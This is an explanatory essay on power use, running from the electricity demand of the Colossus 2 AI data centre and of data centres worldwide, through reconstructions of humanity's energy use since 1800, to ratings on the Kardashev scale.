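One example is Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Its owner, SpaceXAI, has stated that the first cluster of about 110,000 processors has roughly 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes this to mean the servers' power. The other rows in the table below come from the standard ratios in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

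| Level | What it includes | First cluster of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The processors that do most of the calculation | 137 MW |
| Servers | Chips, memory, other processors and internal networking | 210 MW |
| IT power | Servers, plus the switches and management equipment that connect them | 239 MW |
| Whole site | IT power, plus cooling, lighting and losses in power supplies | 335 MW |

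The same cluster could therefore appear in the news as a 210, 239 or 335 MW data centre. The chips account for about two fifths of the site's capacity.

A site's *power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, is the ratio of its total power to its IT power. Epoch distinguishes peak PUE, which compares capacities, from average PUE, which compares the energy used over a period. Peak PUE tends to be slightly higher, because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025, while sites of 30 MW or more averaged 1.44 in a survey by the Uptime Institute.

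Colossus 2 is now the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, with 1,246 MW of IT power. Only weeks earlier, in early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed it at 946 MW, behind a 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

At a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole Colossus 2 site has a capacity of about 1,740 MW at its present size. Data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch, so Colossus 2 would average between 1.0 and 1.4 GW, or 9 to 12 TWh a year. This is close to the site's IT capacity, because the adjustments for PUE and partial use nearly cancel. The result is approximate, since Epoch expects only about 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

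The capacity of a site under construction also has to be averaged over time. According to Epoch, Colossus 2 grew from 239 MW at the start of 2026 to 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. Weighting each figure by the number of days it applied gives an average of 625 MW between January and early November. Multiplying the November capacity by the hours since January would overstate the site's electricity use by half.

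At 1.2 GW, the middle of the range, Colossus 2 would need the output of about one and a third of the 1 GW reactors. It gets much of its electricity from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. If they match the 45% average efficiency of gas power stations, supplying the full 1.2 GW would take 2.7 GW of gas, which equals the primary energy of one such reactor and is 0.014% of the world's energy supply. Turbines chosen because they are quick to install may be less efficient and so burn more gas.

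### All data centres together

Two estimates of the electricity use of the world's data centres in 2025 differ widely. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh, an average of 55 GW. The Energy Institute publishes a figure of 788 TWh, or 90 GW, from the data company S&P Global Energy.

| | IT capacity | Site capacity | Average draw | Yearly use | Share of world electricity consumption |
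|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 at its present size | 1.2 GW | 1.7 GW | 1.0–1.4 GW | 9–12 TWh | 0.03–0.04% |
| The 99 AI sites Epoch tracks | 15.7 GW | 20.4 GW | 12–16 GW | 107–143 TWh | 0.4–0.5% |
| All data centres, 2025 (IEA) | – | – | 55 GW | 485 TWh | 1.7% |
| All data centres, 2025 (S&P) | – | – | 90 GW | 788 TWh | 2.8% |

S&P includes cooling, and the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* lists it among the components of a data centre's consumption, so cooling doesn't explain the difference between the last two rows. Coverage also seems an unlikely explanation, since S&P's figure is higher even though it covers only 47 countries and leaves out small server rooms. S&P starts from installed equipment and makes an assumption about how much of the time it runs, so too high an assumption would inflate the total. The estimates are much closer on growth in 2025, which the IEA puts at 17% and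 S&P at 20%.

Epoch estimates that the 99 sites in its data hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If the remaining capacity uses power at the same rate, all AI data centres together now draw between 27 and 35 GW. This figure is very rough because the confidence interval is so wide, and older chips at other sites may use more power for the same computing capacity.

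Data centres use 0.7% of the world's energy on the IEA's estimate and 1.2% on S&P's. These shares count 2.5 units of primary energy for each unit of electricity, which assumes that data centres draw on an average mix of power stations. Dividing 55 GW by 19 TW gives only 0.3% because, as in the reactor example, it compares electricity with primary energy.

Data centres account for a larger share of the growth in electricity use than of the total. The IEA estimated their consumption at 415 TWh in 2024, so the 2025 figure of 485 TWh was a rise of 70 TWh, about 8% of the worldwide increase. Buildings accounted for nearly 45% of that increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, which counts data centres in this category along with air conditioners, heat pumps and household appliances.

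The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, or 108 GW on average. That is about 3% of the electricity it expects the world to use that year, and only a fifth more than S&P's figure for 2025. Such projections depend heavily on the type of task. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, half the output of a 1 GW reactor. But generating video or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request, according to the IEA.

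### Why electrification can lower the primary total

Electricity use is growing faster than total energy use. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the IEA expects electricity use to grow at least 2.5 times as fast for the rest of the decade, partly because electric cars and heat pumps are replacing equipment that burns fuel. Switching to them can reduce primary energy use even while people drive further and heat more rooms.

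In the Energy Institute's review, Ember writes that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a comparable combustion-engine car. If it needs exactly a third, driving that took 100 units of energy from petrol takes 33 units of electricity. The power station must generate 37 units if the grid and the charger lose 10%. The effect on primary energy depends on the kind of power station.

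| Source of the electricity | Primary energy for driving that took 100 units of petrol |
|---|---|
| Wind, hydro or solar panels | 37 |
| Gas, at 45% efficiency | 82 |
| World average mix | 84 |
| Nuclear, at 33% | 112 |
| Coal, at 32% | 116 |

With wind or solar power, people could drive 2.7 times as far before primary energy returned to its old level. Primary energy rises with electricity from coal or nuclear power. Reactors burn no fossil fuel, but the statistics include their heat. The comparison slightly favours the petrol car because it leaves out the energy refineries use.

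Heat pumps offer a similar saving. They move heat into a building from the air or ground outside, and a typical one delivers about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. A good gas boiler turns 100 units of gas into about 90 units of heat. A heat pump would need about 30 units of electricity to deliver the same heat. Even if a gas power station supplied that electricity, it would burn only about 74 units of gas.

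Changing the type of power station also saves primary energy. Renewable generation grew by 861 TWh in 2025, mostly from solar and wind, and added about 3.1 EJ to the world total. Coal power stations would have burned 9.7 EJ to produce the same electricity, and the world's energy supply would have grown by about 2.5% instead of 1.4% (without adjusting for the leap year).

Part of this saving arises because statisticians don't count the sunlight that solar panels fail to convert. Ember's description of solar power as two to three times more efficient than power from heat depends on the same counting rule. The reduction in fuel burned does not.

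Replacing the whole 19 TW would therefore take much less than 19 TW of electricity. Useful energy was about 6.6 TW in 2023. If electric equipment turned 85% of its electricity into useful energy, it would need 7.8 TW to provide the same services. Heat pumps would lower this figure. Aircraft, ships and chemical plants would raise it, because many of them would need fuels or raw materials made with electricity, and making a fuel this way takes more energy than the fuel contains. Batteries and other storage would also raise it, because they lose some energy.

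An all-electric world with today's services might therefore need around 8 TW of electricity, more than twice the present supply. The 7,000 reactors that match humanity's primary energy use would generate 6.3 TW of electricity, somewhat less than needed, while 21,000 would generate more than twice what is needed.

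## Reconstructing humanity's power use since before 1800

The United Nations has compiled yearly energy figures for all countries only since 1950, according to the French online Encyclopédie de l'énergie. For earlier years, historians combine scattered records of mining, trade and population. These mostly cover coal and other traded fuels. The Encyclopédie estimates that such fuels supplied less than 5% of the energy people used outside their own bodies in the early nineteenth century. Almost all of the total for 1800 is therefore energy that nobody measured.

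### Multiplying people by watts

Where no statistics exist, historians estimate how much energy an average person used and multiply it by the population. The economic historian Paolo Malanima (2022), in *World Energy Consumption*, does this for eight regions of the world from 1820 onwards. He estimates three items in this way:

- *Food.* Average intake has stayed between about 2,000 and 3,500 kilocalories per person per day, so large errors are unlikely. For regions without old records, Malanima infers food from income, using a relationship across 154 countries in which doubling income raises intake by about 7%.
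- *Firewood.* He assumes that a kilogram of wood contains 3,000 kilocalories. National studies cover North America and much of Western Europe. For the other six regions he takes an existing estimate for 1850 and assumes that people burned the same amount in 1820.
- *Feed for working animals.* He converts the animals into horse equivalents, counting an ox or buffalo as 0.67 of a horse and a donkey as 0.3, and gives each horse equivalent 23,000 kilocalories a day. For China he assumes 0.06 horse equivalents per person, which adds 1,380 kilocalories a day for each inhabitant.

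One kilocalorie a day is an average of 0.0485 watts. Malanima's figures imply a world population of about 1.05 billion in 1820, which gives the following totals.

| Item, 1820 | Kilocalories per person per day | Watts per person | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2,241 | 109 | 0.11 TW |
| Firewood | 5,487 | 266 | 0.28 TW |
| Feed for working animals | 1,776 | 86 | 0.09 TW |
| Coal | 650 | 32 | 0.03 TW |
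| Total | 10,154 | 492 | 0.52 TW |

Firewood use varied widely around the average. North Americans, with forests all around them, burned about 21 kilograms of wood per person per day, while people in Asia burned 1.4 kilograms.

Malanima leaves out windmills, watermills and sailing ships because they supplied less than 1% of the energy. Victor Court, whose series Malanima compares with his own, puts their share at 0.85% in 1820, which works out at 7 or 8 GW worldwide. They were more important than their share suggests because they delivered motion directly, while most firewood only cooked food and warmed rooms.

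The same method can be used for earlier centuries because energy use per person changed slowly in farming societies. If roughly half a billion people lived in 1500 and each used the 460 watts of food, wood and feed in the table, humanity's power use was about 0.23 TW. This is only an illustration, but it shows that there is little to estimate besides population and firewood use.

### How far the reconstructions disagree

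The best-known long series of world energy use comes from the energy scientist Vaclav Smil. *How have the world's energy sources changed over the last two centuries?* (Ritchie, 2021) uses it for the years before 1965 and Energy Institute data after that. Smil's figures for traditional biomass cover wood, charcoal, crop waste and dung, according to Our World in Data, but leave out food and animal feed. His total for 1800 is about 0.64 TW.

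The energy economist Jean-Marie Martin-Amouroux also counts biomass but not food or feed. His series, published in Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000*, starts at 305 Mtoe in 1800, or 0.40 TW.

| Year | Smil | Martin-Amouroux | Malanima | Malanima without food and feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.64 TW | 0.40 TW | – | – |
| 1820 | 0.72 TW | 0.48 TW | 0.52 TW | 0.31 TW |
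| 1900 | 1.4 TW | 1.45 TW | 1.51 TW | 1.17 TW |

Malanima reports that his total for 1820 is 28% lower than Smil's, but his total includes food and feed. Without them, Smil's total is more than twice Malanima's. Nearly all of the difference is in firewood and similar fuels, which Smil puts at 22 EJ a year, or 0.70 TW, and Malanima at 0.28 TW. Smil's figure implies that the average person burned more than 4 kilograms of wood a day, compared with less than 2 for Malanima's.

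The lower figure seems more plausible for wood. Western Europe has some of the best records, and people there each burned about 1.8 kilograms a day in 1820. For the world to average 4 kilograms, people in Asia, who made up two-thirds of the population and mostly lived in warmer places, would have had to burn far more than Western Europeans. But part of the gap may be straw and dung that Malanima's estimate misses. Malanima notes that Smil doesn't report his methods or sources, so nobody can trace the difference to a particular assumption.

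By 1900 the three totals are within 10% of each other, but this agreement is partly luck. For that year, Martin-Amouroux counts 581 Mtoe of biomass, while Malanima counts 316 Mtoe of firewood, plus food and feed that happen to make up the difference.

Malanima calculates that an error of 20% in each traditional source would produce an error of only 5% to 10% in the total. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and so partly cancel. Their independence is doubtful for firewood, because the figures for six regions rest on the same assumption about 1850. If that assumption is wrong, it probably shifts several of those figures in the same direction.

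For 1800, a range of 0.4 to 0.64 TW is therefore better than a single figure. Moving from one end of the range to the other changes the Kardashev rating by only 0.02, but it affects estimates of growth much more. Malanima finds that energy use per person almost doubled between 1820 and 1900, while Court's series, which includes more firewood at the start, shows a rise of 17%.

### Joining old and new series

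No single series runs from 1800 to 2025, so the table below combines three. It uses Smil's figures for the first two dates, Malanima's figures without food and feed for the middle two, and the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*, formerly published by the oil company BP, for the last two.

Malanima uses his own factors to estimate the energy that enters a power plant, dividing its electricity output by 0.90 for hydro, 0.30 for nuclear and 0.25 for wind and solar. This makes little difference to his total for 1965 but raises his recent totals considerably.

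| Year | Average power | Source | Energy counted | Rule for non-fossil electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.64 TW | Smil | Biomass and coal | None needed |
| 1900 | 1.4 TW | Smil | Biomass and traded energy | Makes almost no difference |
| 1965 | 5.6 TW | Malanima | Firewood (0.6 TW) and traded energy | Energy entering the plant |
| 2000 | 13.2 TW | Malanima | Firewood (0.8 TW) and traded energy | Energy entering the plant |
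| 2015 | About 17 TW | BP, older editions | Traded energy | Substitution at 38% |
| 2015 | 16.6 TW | Energy Institute | Traded energy | Physical energy content |
| 2025 | 19.0 TW | Energy Institute | Traded energy | Physical energy content |

The two rows for 2015 differ because the rule for electricity changed. The Energy Institute's present figure for that year is 523.80 EJ. Comparing 17 TW from an old edition with 19.0 TW from the new one gives growth of 1.1% a year for the decade, while using the present series for both years gives 1.4%.

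The series breaks again between 2000 and 2015, because the 2000 figure includes firewood and the 2015 figure does not. Power use rises from 13.2 to 16.6 TW, which appears to be growth of 1.5% a year. Without firewood, the 2000 figure is 12.4 TW and growth is 2.0% a year.

Series that include biomass throughout have a different problem, because Smil's figures end in 2015. For later years, Ritchie, Rosado and Roser (2023), in *Direct primary energy from hydropower*, assume that traditional biomass use stayed at a similar level, so their total for 2025 doesn't reflect any change in wood burning since 2015.

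### Growth by period

Growth rates are more reliable when both years come from one series. The next table uses Malanima's totals, which include food and feed, up to 2015 and the Energy Institute's totals after that. It splits each rate into growth in population and growth in use per person, which add up to the total apart from rounding.

| Period | Total, per year | Population | Use per person |
|---|---|---|---|
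| 1820–1900 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 1973–2000 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 2000–2015 | 2.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 2015–2025 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

For the whole nineteenth century, Smil's figures give growth of 0.8% a year and Martin-Amouroux's give 1.3%. Both series show growth accelerating after 1950. Martin-Amouroux's totals grew by 1.4% a year from 1900 to 1950 and by 4.5% from 1950 to 1970.

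Between 1950 and 1973, population and energy use per person each grew about 2% a year, so total use rose to two and a half times its 1950 level. Growth in use per person then almost stopped for a generation. It resumed after 2000, mainly because of China, and has since slowed again. In the last decade, population growth accounted for over two-thirds of the increase in total use.

### Rich countries and the rest

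The world average hides opposite regional trends. These figures, in watts per person, are Malanima's regional totals divided by his population figures. They stop at 2019 to exclude the pandemic.

| Region | 1973 | 2000 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11,800 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| Western Europe | 4,700 | 5,400 | 5,000 |
| Asia, without the Middle East | 900 | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| Africa | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
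| World | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,800 |

In 1973 energy use per person was about the same in Asia and Africa. By 2019 it had more than doubled in Asia and risen by about an eighth in Africa. North Americans used slightly less per person than in 1973, but still five times as much as people in Asia.

The table also shows why the world average hardly changed between 1973 and 2000. Use per person rose or held steady in every region except Eastern Europe, but the population grew fastest in the regions where it was lowest, which pulled the average down.

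The Energy Institute describes the same shift in terms of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 1965 its members had a quarter of the world's population and used 70% of its energy, about seven times as much per person as everyone else. They now use a third of the world's energy. Fossil fuel use grew by 47.8 EJ over the last decade. The Asia-Pacific region accounted for 44.5 EJ of that growth, while Europe's use fell by 15%.

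Some of the levelling off in rich countries comes from trade. Malanima assigns energy to the country that burns the fuel, so when a European buys a Chinese washing machine, the coal burned to make its steel counts toward Asia's total.

### Why new sources have mostly added to old ones

Wood, coal and oil succeeded one another in their shares of energy use, but not in the amounts used, although histories of energy often present them as successive ages. The next table converts Malanima's figures for five sources to terawatts.

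| Source | 1820 | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewood | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Feed for working animals | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Coal | 0.03 | 0.70 | 1.46 | 3.41 | 5.59 |
| Oil | 0 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 4.75 | 6.27 |
| Natural gas | 0 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 2.79 | 4.44 |

Coal's share of world energy fell from 53% in 1910 to 24% in 2000, while the amount of coal burned more than tripled. Firewood's share fell from 54% in 1820 to about 4% in 2019, even though the amount burned almost tripled. The rise in biomass is even larger in Martin-Amouroux's series.

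One reason is that new sources created new uses. Most of the oil that cars and aircraft burned did not replace coal, and power stations created new demand for coal. The old and new sources also grew in different places. Firewood had almost disappeared from England by the mid-nineteenth century, but its use kept growing in Asia, Africa and Latin America because the rural population was growing.

When total demand is growing, a new energy source reduces the use of old ones only if its supply grows by more than total demand does. In 2025 the world's energy supply rose by about 8 EJ and renewable power added about 3 EJ, so the use of other sources grew too. According to the Energy Institute, renewables, including hydro, supplied 30% of the increase between 2016 and 2025, compared with less than 5% two decades earlier.

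Renewables have kept fossil fuel use lower than it would otherwise have been, but they have not yet made it fall worldwide. Within a country, new sources can replace old ones. Ritchie points out that coal generated nearly two-thirds of Britain's electricity in 1990, just under a third in 2010 and about 1% a decade later. Britain's energy use was not growing fast enough to absorb both coal and the new sources.

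### Oil shocks, recessions and the pandemic

In 1973 oil supplied 46% of the world's energy, and members of the exporters' group OPEC produced half of that oil. They raised prices and cut off several large customers that year, and the Iranian revolution disrupted supply again in 1979. By 1980 crude oil cost ten times as much as at the start of the 1970s, adjusted for inflation.

The Energy Institute calculates that oil use was growing by 7.8% a year before the first oil shock, fast enough to double about every nine years. Growth slowed to 2.2% a year until 1979, and then oil use fell and took ten years to recover. In Malanima's series, it fell by 0.46 TW between 1979 and 1983. Coal, gas and nuclear power grew by 0.42 TW over the same years, and the world total in 1983 was about 1% higher than in 1979.

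The shocks therefore had a lasting effect on the growth rate but barely reduced the total. Governments and companies introduced more efficient cars and stopped burning oil in power stations, and those changes remained when oil became cheap again.

Earlier crises caused much deeper falls. Between 1929 and 1932, world energy use fell by 14% and coal use by 27%. World energy use also fell by 6% in 1945. The collapse of communism cut energy use in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union by a third in the 1990s, or 0.77 TW. Without that fall, world energy use would have grown by 1.8% a year in that decade instead of 1.3%.

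In 2020, Malanima's total fell by 2.4%, about half the fall in statistics of traded energy. His total includes food, which people ate as much of as before, and firewood, which rose slightly in his figures. He also counts four units of energy for each unit of wind or solar power, so these sources offset more of the fall in oil. The pandemic does not seem to have changed the trend as much as the oil shocks did. By 2025, supply from every major source had reached a record, according to Kearney, a consultancy that partners with the Energy Institute.

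### Useful energy has grown faster

Primary energy figures understate how much more people can do with energy now than in 1820. A steam engine at the start of the nineteenth century turned about 1% of the energy in its coal into motion, according to Malanima. A modern coal power station turns about a third into electricity, and an electric motor wastes little of that. The overall efficiency of the world's power plants, including dams, rose from about 6% in 1900 to 39% in 1980 and 43% in 2017.

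Malanima's total for primary energy grew about 42-fold between 1820 and 2019. Nobody measured useful energy in 1820, but if 15% of primary energy was useful then, which is roughly the efficiency of human muscle, and a third is useful now, useful energy grew about 90-fold. That is 2.3% a year, compared with 1.9% for primary energy.

Estimates for recent years also show useful energy growing faster than primary energy. Grubler and colleagues put useful energy at 169 EJ in 2005, and an estimate based on *Reframing energy for the age of electricity* puts it at 251 EJ in 2023. Both figures include fuels used as raw materials. The increase implies growth of 2.2% a year, compared with roughly 1.4% for primary energy. Different researchers produced the two estimates of useful energy, so some of the gap between these growth rates may come from differences in method.

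Electrification has also increased the share of energy lost before it reaches users, because power stations turn some of their fuel's energy into waste heat. When human and animal work is included, the share of primary energy that reached users fell from 79% in 1971 to 72% in 2020. More efficient devices, including electric cars, have made up for this loss.

Economic output has also become less closely linked to energy use. Malanima found that each 1% increase in energy use between 1820 and 1913 came with about a 1% increase in output. Over the last decade, the world economy grew by 2.7% a year while fossil fuel use grew by 1%.

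### Exponential, linear or slowing

Neither exponential growth (a constant percentage each year) nor linear growth (a constant number of terawatts each year) fits the record for the whole period.

Malanima's totals imply that humanity's power use grew by an average of 1.9% a year from 1820 to 2019. At a constant 1.9%, it would have reached 5.9 TW in 1950, but the actual figure was 3.5 TW. Until 1973 the growth rate was rising, so power use grew faster than exponentially. The curve for the early decades is smooth partly because the method multiplies a slowly growing population by nearly constant amounts of wood and feed per person, so it leaves out yearly changes caused by harvests and winters.

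Traded energy has grown in close to a straight line since 1965, from 4.9 TW that year to 19.0 TW in 2025. The increase averaged 0.24 TW a year, both over the whole period and between 2015 and 2025. An increase of that size was 4.8% of the total in 1965 and is 1.3% now.

The line is less regular when viewed decade by decade. Malanima's total grew by 4.3% a year in the 1960s, 2.9% in the 1970s, 1.9% in the 1980s and 1.3% in the 1990s, then by 2.5% a year between 2000 and 2010 as China industrialised. Broadly, growth accelerated until 1973 and then slowed, with one large interruption in the 2000s. We cannot tell from the curve whether another country or a new use of energy will cause a second interruption.

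The choice of start date can make the same record look fast or slow.

| Period | Average growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–2019 | 1.9% | 37 years |
| 1900–2019 | 2.3% | 31 years |
| 1950–2019 | 2.7% | 26 years |
| 1973–2019 | 1.9% | 36 years |
| 2000–2019 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| 2015–2025 (Energy Institute) | 1.4% | 51 years |

Starting in 1950 gives the highest rate because it includes all of the post-war boom and leaves out the slower decades before it. At that rate, humanity's power use would double in about half the time it would take at the pace of the last ten years.

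## Rating a civilisation on the Kardashev scale

A Kardashev rating depends on a civilisation's average power and, even more, on the version of the scale. Humanity's 19.04 TW in 2025 is well above Type I as Kardashev defined it in 1964. The same power rates 0.73 on the decimal scale that most writers now use, and 0.67 by a formula published in 2026.

### The transmitter problem of 1964

Kardashev, a radio astronomer, wanted to know what kind of civilisation could send information across the galaxy. According to *The Kardashev scale*, an article on Space.com, his five-page paper is mainly about how strong a signal would have to be for the radio telescopes of the time to detect it. *Classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (Ivanov, 2020) describes the scale as a by-product of that work.

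A transmitter that broadcasts in all directions needs a lot of power because its signal spreads over a growing sphere. The power required rises with the square of the distance, so reaching a telescope twice as far away takes four times the power. According to *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (Gray, 2021), a continuous broadcast needs about 10^15 watts, or 1,000 TW, for a 100-metre telescope to detect it from 1,000 light years away. A transmitter that used all of humanity's 19 TW would therefore have a range of about 140 light years, in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across.

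That much power only makes a signal detectable, and a message with a lot of content needs more. Kardashev estimated that humanity's publications held about 10^14 bits of information, based on 100 million publications of a million bits each. Sending them all at a billion bits per second would take about 28 hours.

According to Lemarchand's *Detectability of Extraterrestrial Technological Activities* (1993), a Type II civilisation that put most of its power into transmitting could send the contents of 100,000 average books across the galaxy in 100 seconds. A Type I civilisation has 10^14 times less power. If the time rises in proportion, sending the same books would take it 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

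Nielsen (2014) points out in *What Kardashev Really Said* that, in Kardashev's scheme, civilisations like ours listen for signals transmitted by Types II and III. Ćirković likewise describes the scale as a practical way to sort possible search targets by their effect on their physical surroundings.

Kardashev suggested two candidates, the radio sources CTA-21 and CTA-102. A Soviet colleague, Sholomitskii, then reported that the signal from CTA-102 varied, and the idea that it might be artificial caused a brief sensation, according to daviddarling.info's *Kardashev civilizations*. Astronomers now know that CTA-102 is the bright core of a distant galaxy.

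### How Type I moved from 4 TW to 10,000 TW

Kardashev set the Type I threshold at 4 TW, based on the energy use of his time. Traded energy alone came to 4.9 TW in 1965, so by this definition humanity passed Type I about six decades ago and now uses 4.8 times the threshold.

Nielsen notes that Kardashev required only a level "close to" Earth's at the time and never said how close. He argues that even on a strict reading, humanity must have passed that level by now. In 2014 he wrote that energy use was well on its way to quadrupling since Kardashev's paper. Energy use in 2025 was 3.9 times that of 1965.

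The astronomer Carl Sagan proposed adding decimal steps to the scale in his 1973 book *The Cosmic Connection* because he thought the gaps between the types were too wide to be useful. He set Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts, Type 1.1 at 10^17 watts and so on, and rated humanity at about 0.7.

In Kardashev's figures, Type II has 100 trillion times the power of Type I, and Type III has 100 billion times the power of Type II. Sagan described each of these gaps as a factor of about ten billion, which fits only his own, evenly spaced levels. His Type 1.0 has 2,500 times the power of Kardashev's Type I.

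Sagan gave no reason for choosing 10^16 watts. Gray thought Sagan wanted the series 10^16, 10^26 and 10^36, although the book lists only the first few decimal types. Sagan may also have been thinking of sunlight, but Earth intercepts 17 × 10^16 watts of it.

Lemarchand made the link to sunlight explicit by defining Type I as a level "near" that of present-day civilisation, with an energy capability equal to the sunlight that reaches Earth. He gave its power as 10^16 to 10^17 watts. The definition contradicts itself, because the sunlight Earth intercepts, 1.7 × 10^17 watts, is some 9,000 times the power humanity uses. That figure is also above his range. Gray searched the literature and traced the first mention of sunlight to a 1994 paper by Lemarchand, but the same definition was already in print in December 1993, in the text of a talk from November 1992.

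Later versions of the scale set still other power levels. *Starry Messages* (Carrigan, 2010) puts Type I at 2 × 10^17 watts, roughly all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and also reports Kardashev's original figure. The online book xenology.info puts planetary societies at 10^15 watts. Sagan had ruled out a Type IV, joking that such a civilisation "by definition talks only to itself". In 2020 Gray kept Sagan's even steps but added a level at each end: Type 0 at a million watts, which he compared to the muscle power of several thousand people, and Type 4 at 10^46 watts, roughly the power of all the stars in the observable universe.

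| Version | Type I | Type II | Type III | Type I as a multiple of humanity's power in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev, 1964 | 4 × 10^12 W | 4 × 10^26 W | 4 × 10^37 W | 0.2 |
| xenology.info | 10^15 W | 10^26 W | 10^37 W | 53 |
| Sagan and Gray | 10^16 W | 10^26 W | 10^36 W | 525 |
| Lemarchand | 10^16 to 10^17 W | 4 × 10^26 W | 4 × 10^37 W | 525 to 5,250 |
| Carrigan | 2 × 10^17 W | 4 × 10^26 W | 4 × 10^37 W | 10,500 |

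Versions of the scale differ by a factor of 50,000 on Type I but by no more than a factor of four on Type II, because they all base Type II on the output of a star like the Sun.

Popular accounts often merge these versions. Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) credits Kardashev with the figure of 10^16 watts. Daviddarling.info combines Kardashev's description of Type I with Sagan's number, so it gives humanity's present power consumption as about 10^16 watts, which is over 500 times too high. Nielsen quotes the historian George Basalla, who first describes Type I as similar to modern societies and then says Earth has not reached it because people cannot capture all the sunlight.

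Gray's version of Sagan's levels is the best choice for a numerical rating, because it allows decimals and doesn't depend on how much energy humanity used in a particular year. Sources use different wattages for "Type I", so it's worth checking which one is meant when no figure is given.

### Deriving the formula

Sagan's levels are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line connects them:

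1. At Type 1.0 the power is 10^16 watts, and its logarithm is 16. At Type 2.0 the logarithm is 26.
2. Each whole type therefore adds 10 to the logarithm, and each tenth of a type adds 1.
3. Going down one whole type from 16 gives 6, so Type 0 is 10^6 watts, or one megawatt.
4. The logarithm of the power is therefore 10K + 6, where K is the rating.
5. Solving for K gives K = (log10 P − 6) / 10, with P in watts.

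Gray also states the rule in words, as one tenth of the logarithm of the power in megawatts. The power in watts for a given rating K is P = 10^(10K + 6), so a rating of 0.8 means 10^14 watts, or 100 TW.

For 2025, the logarithm of humanity's power is 13.280. Subtracting 6 leaves 7.280, and dividing by 10 gives a rating of 0.728.

The formula accepts any number, including the wrong one. These are the results of four easy mistakes with the 2025 total.

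| Mistake | Rating |
|---|---|
| Entering 19.04, the number of terawatts, instead of watts | −0.47 |
| Treating 166,750 terawatt-hours as terawatts | 1.12 |
| Entering the year's energy in joules | 1.48 |
| Using the natural logarithm instead of the base-ten one | 2.46 |

A negative rating for humanity is obviously wrong, and so is one above 2, which would mean that humanity uses as much power as a star emits. A rating of 1.12 is harder to recognise as an error, because a civilisation that used all the sunlight reaching Earth would have that rating.

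### Who wrote the formula

Writers usually credit the equation to Sagan, as Carrigan does, but Gray found no equation in *The Cosmic Connection*, the source most of them cite. The earliest version he found in a literature search was in a Wikipedia article dated 27 November 2004, more than 30 years after the book. The article cited Sagan's book as its source.

Gray may have missed an older version of the equation. Sagan still deserves credit for the scale because the equation can be derived from his examples, although the source usually cited for it contains only those examples.

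Gray found that a 2014 paper by the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues gives the equation's unit of power as 10 megawatts, although the equation works only with units of one megawatt. Using the 10-megawatt unit would make every civilisation's rating 0.1 too low, so humanity today would rate 0.63 instead of 0.73.

Carrigan's paper contains a different mismatch. It sets Type I at 2 × 10^17 watts, but the formula it prints gives that power a rating of 1.13. A civilisation could therefore rate 1.0 by the formula with a twentieth of the power the paper requires for Type I.

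### Ratings from a power station to a galaxy

The next table applies the formula to powers of very different sizes. The historical figures come from the series used to reconstruct humanity's energy use, and the Milky Way's output is shown as a range of published estimates.

| Source or user | Power | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A person at rest | 100 W | −0.40 |
| A 1 GW power plant at full output | 10^9 W | 0.30 |
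| The Three Gorges dam, average for 2025 | 1.09 × 10^10 W | 0.40 |
| Humanity in 1800 | 0.64 TW | 0.581 |
| Humanity in 1900 | 1.4 TW | 0.615 |
| Humanity in 1965, traded energy | 4.9 TW | 0.669 |
| Humanity in 2000 | 13.2 TW | 0.712 |
| Humanity in 2015 | 16.6 TW | 0.722 |
| Humanity in 2025 | 19.04 TW | 0.728 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10^17 W | 1.12 |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 2.06 |
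| The Milky Way | 0.9 to 2.6 × 10^37 W | 3.1 |

Between 1800 and 2025, humanity's power use grew about 30-fold, and its Kardashev rating rose by 0.147. Using the lower estimate of 0.40 TW for 1800 gives a starting rating of 0.560 and a rise of 0.168. The 1965 rating becomes 0.675 if the total includes firewood. Growth over the last ten years added 0.006 to the rating.

A nuclear reactor's rating depends little on how its output is measured. A 1 GW reactor rates 0.30 by its electrical capacity. At a capacity factor of 90%, it produces an average of about 2.7 GW of heat, which rates 0.34. Humanity uses thousands of times as much power as one reactor, yet its rating is only 0.73.

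The Sun rates 2.06 because Sagan set Type 2.0 at a round number, about a quarter of the Sun's actual output. The Milky Way rates slightly above 3 for a similar reason. Gray thought the lower round number was reasonable for galaxies because the Milky Way is larger than most.

Ratings can also be negative, which means power use is below one megawatt. Carrigan extends the scale down to several thousand fleas, at −1, and a single microbe, at −2.

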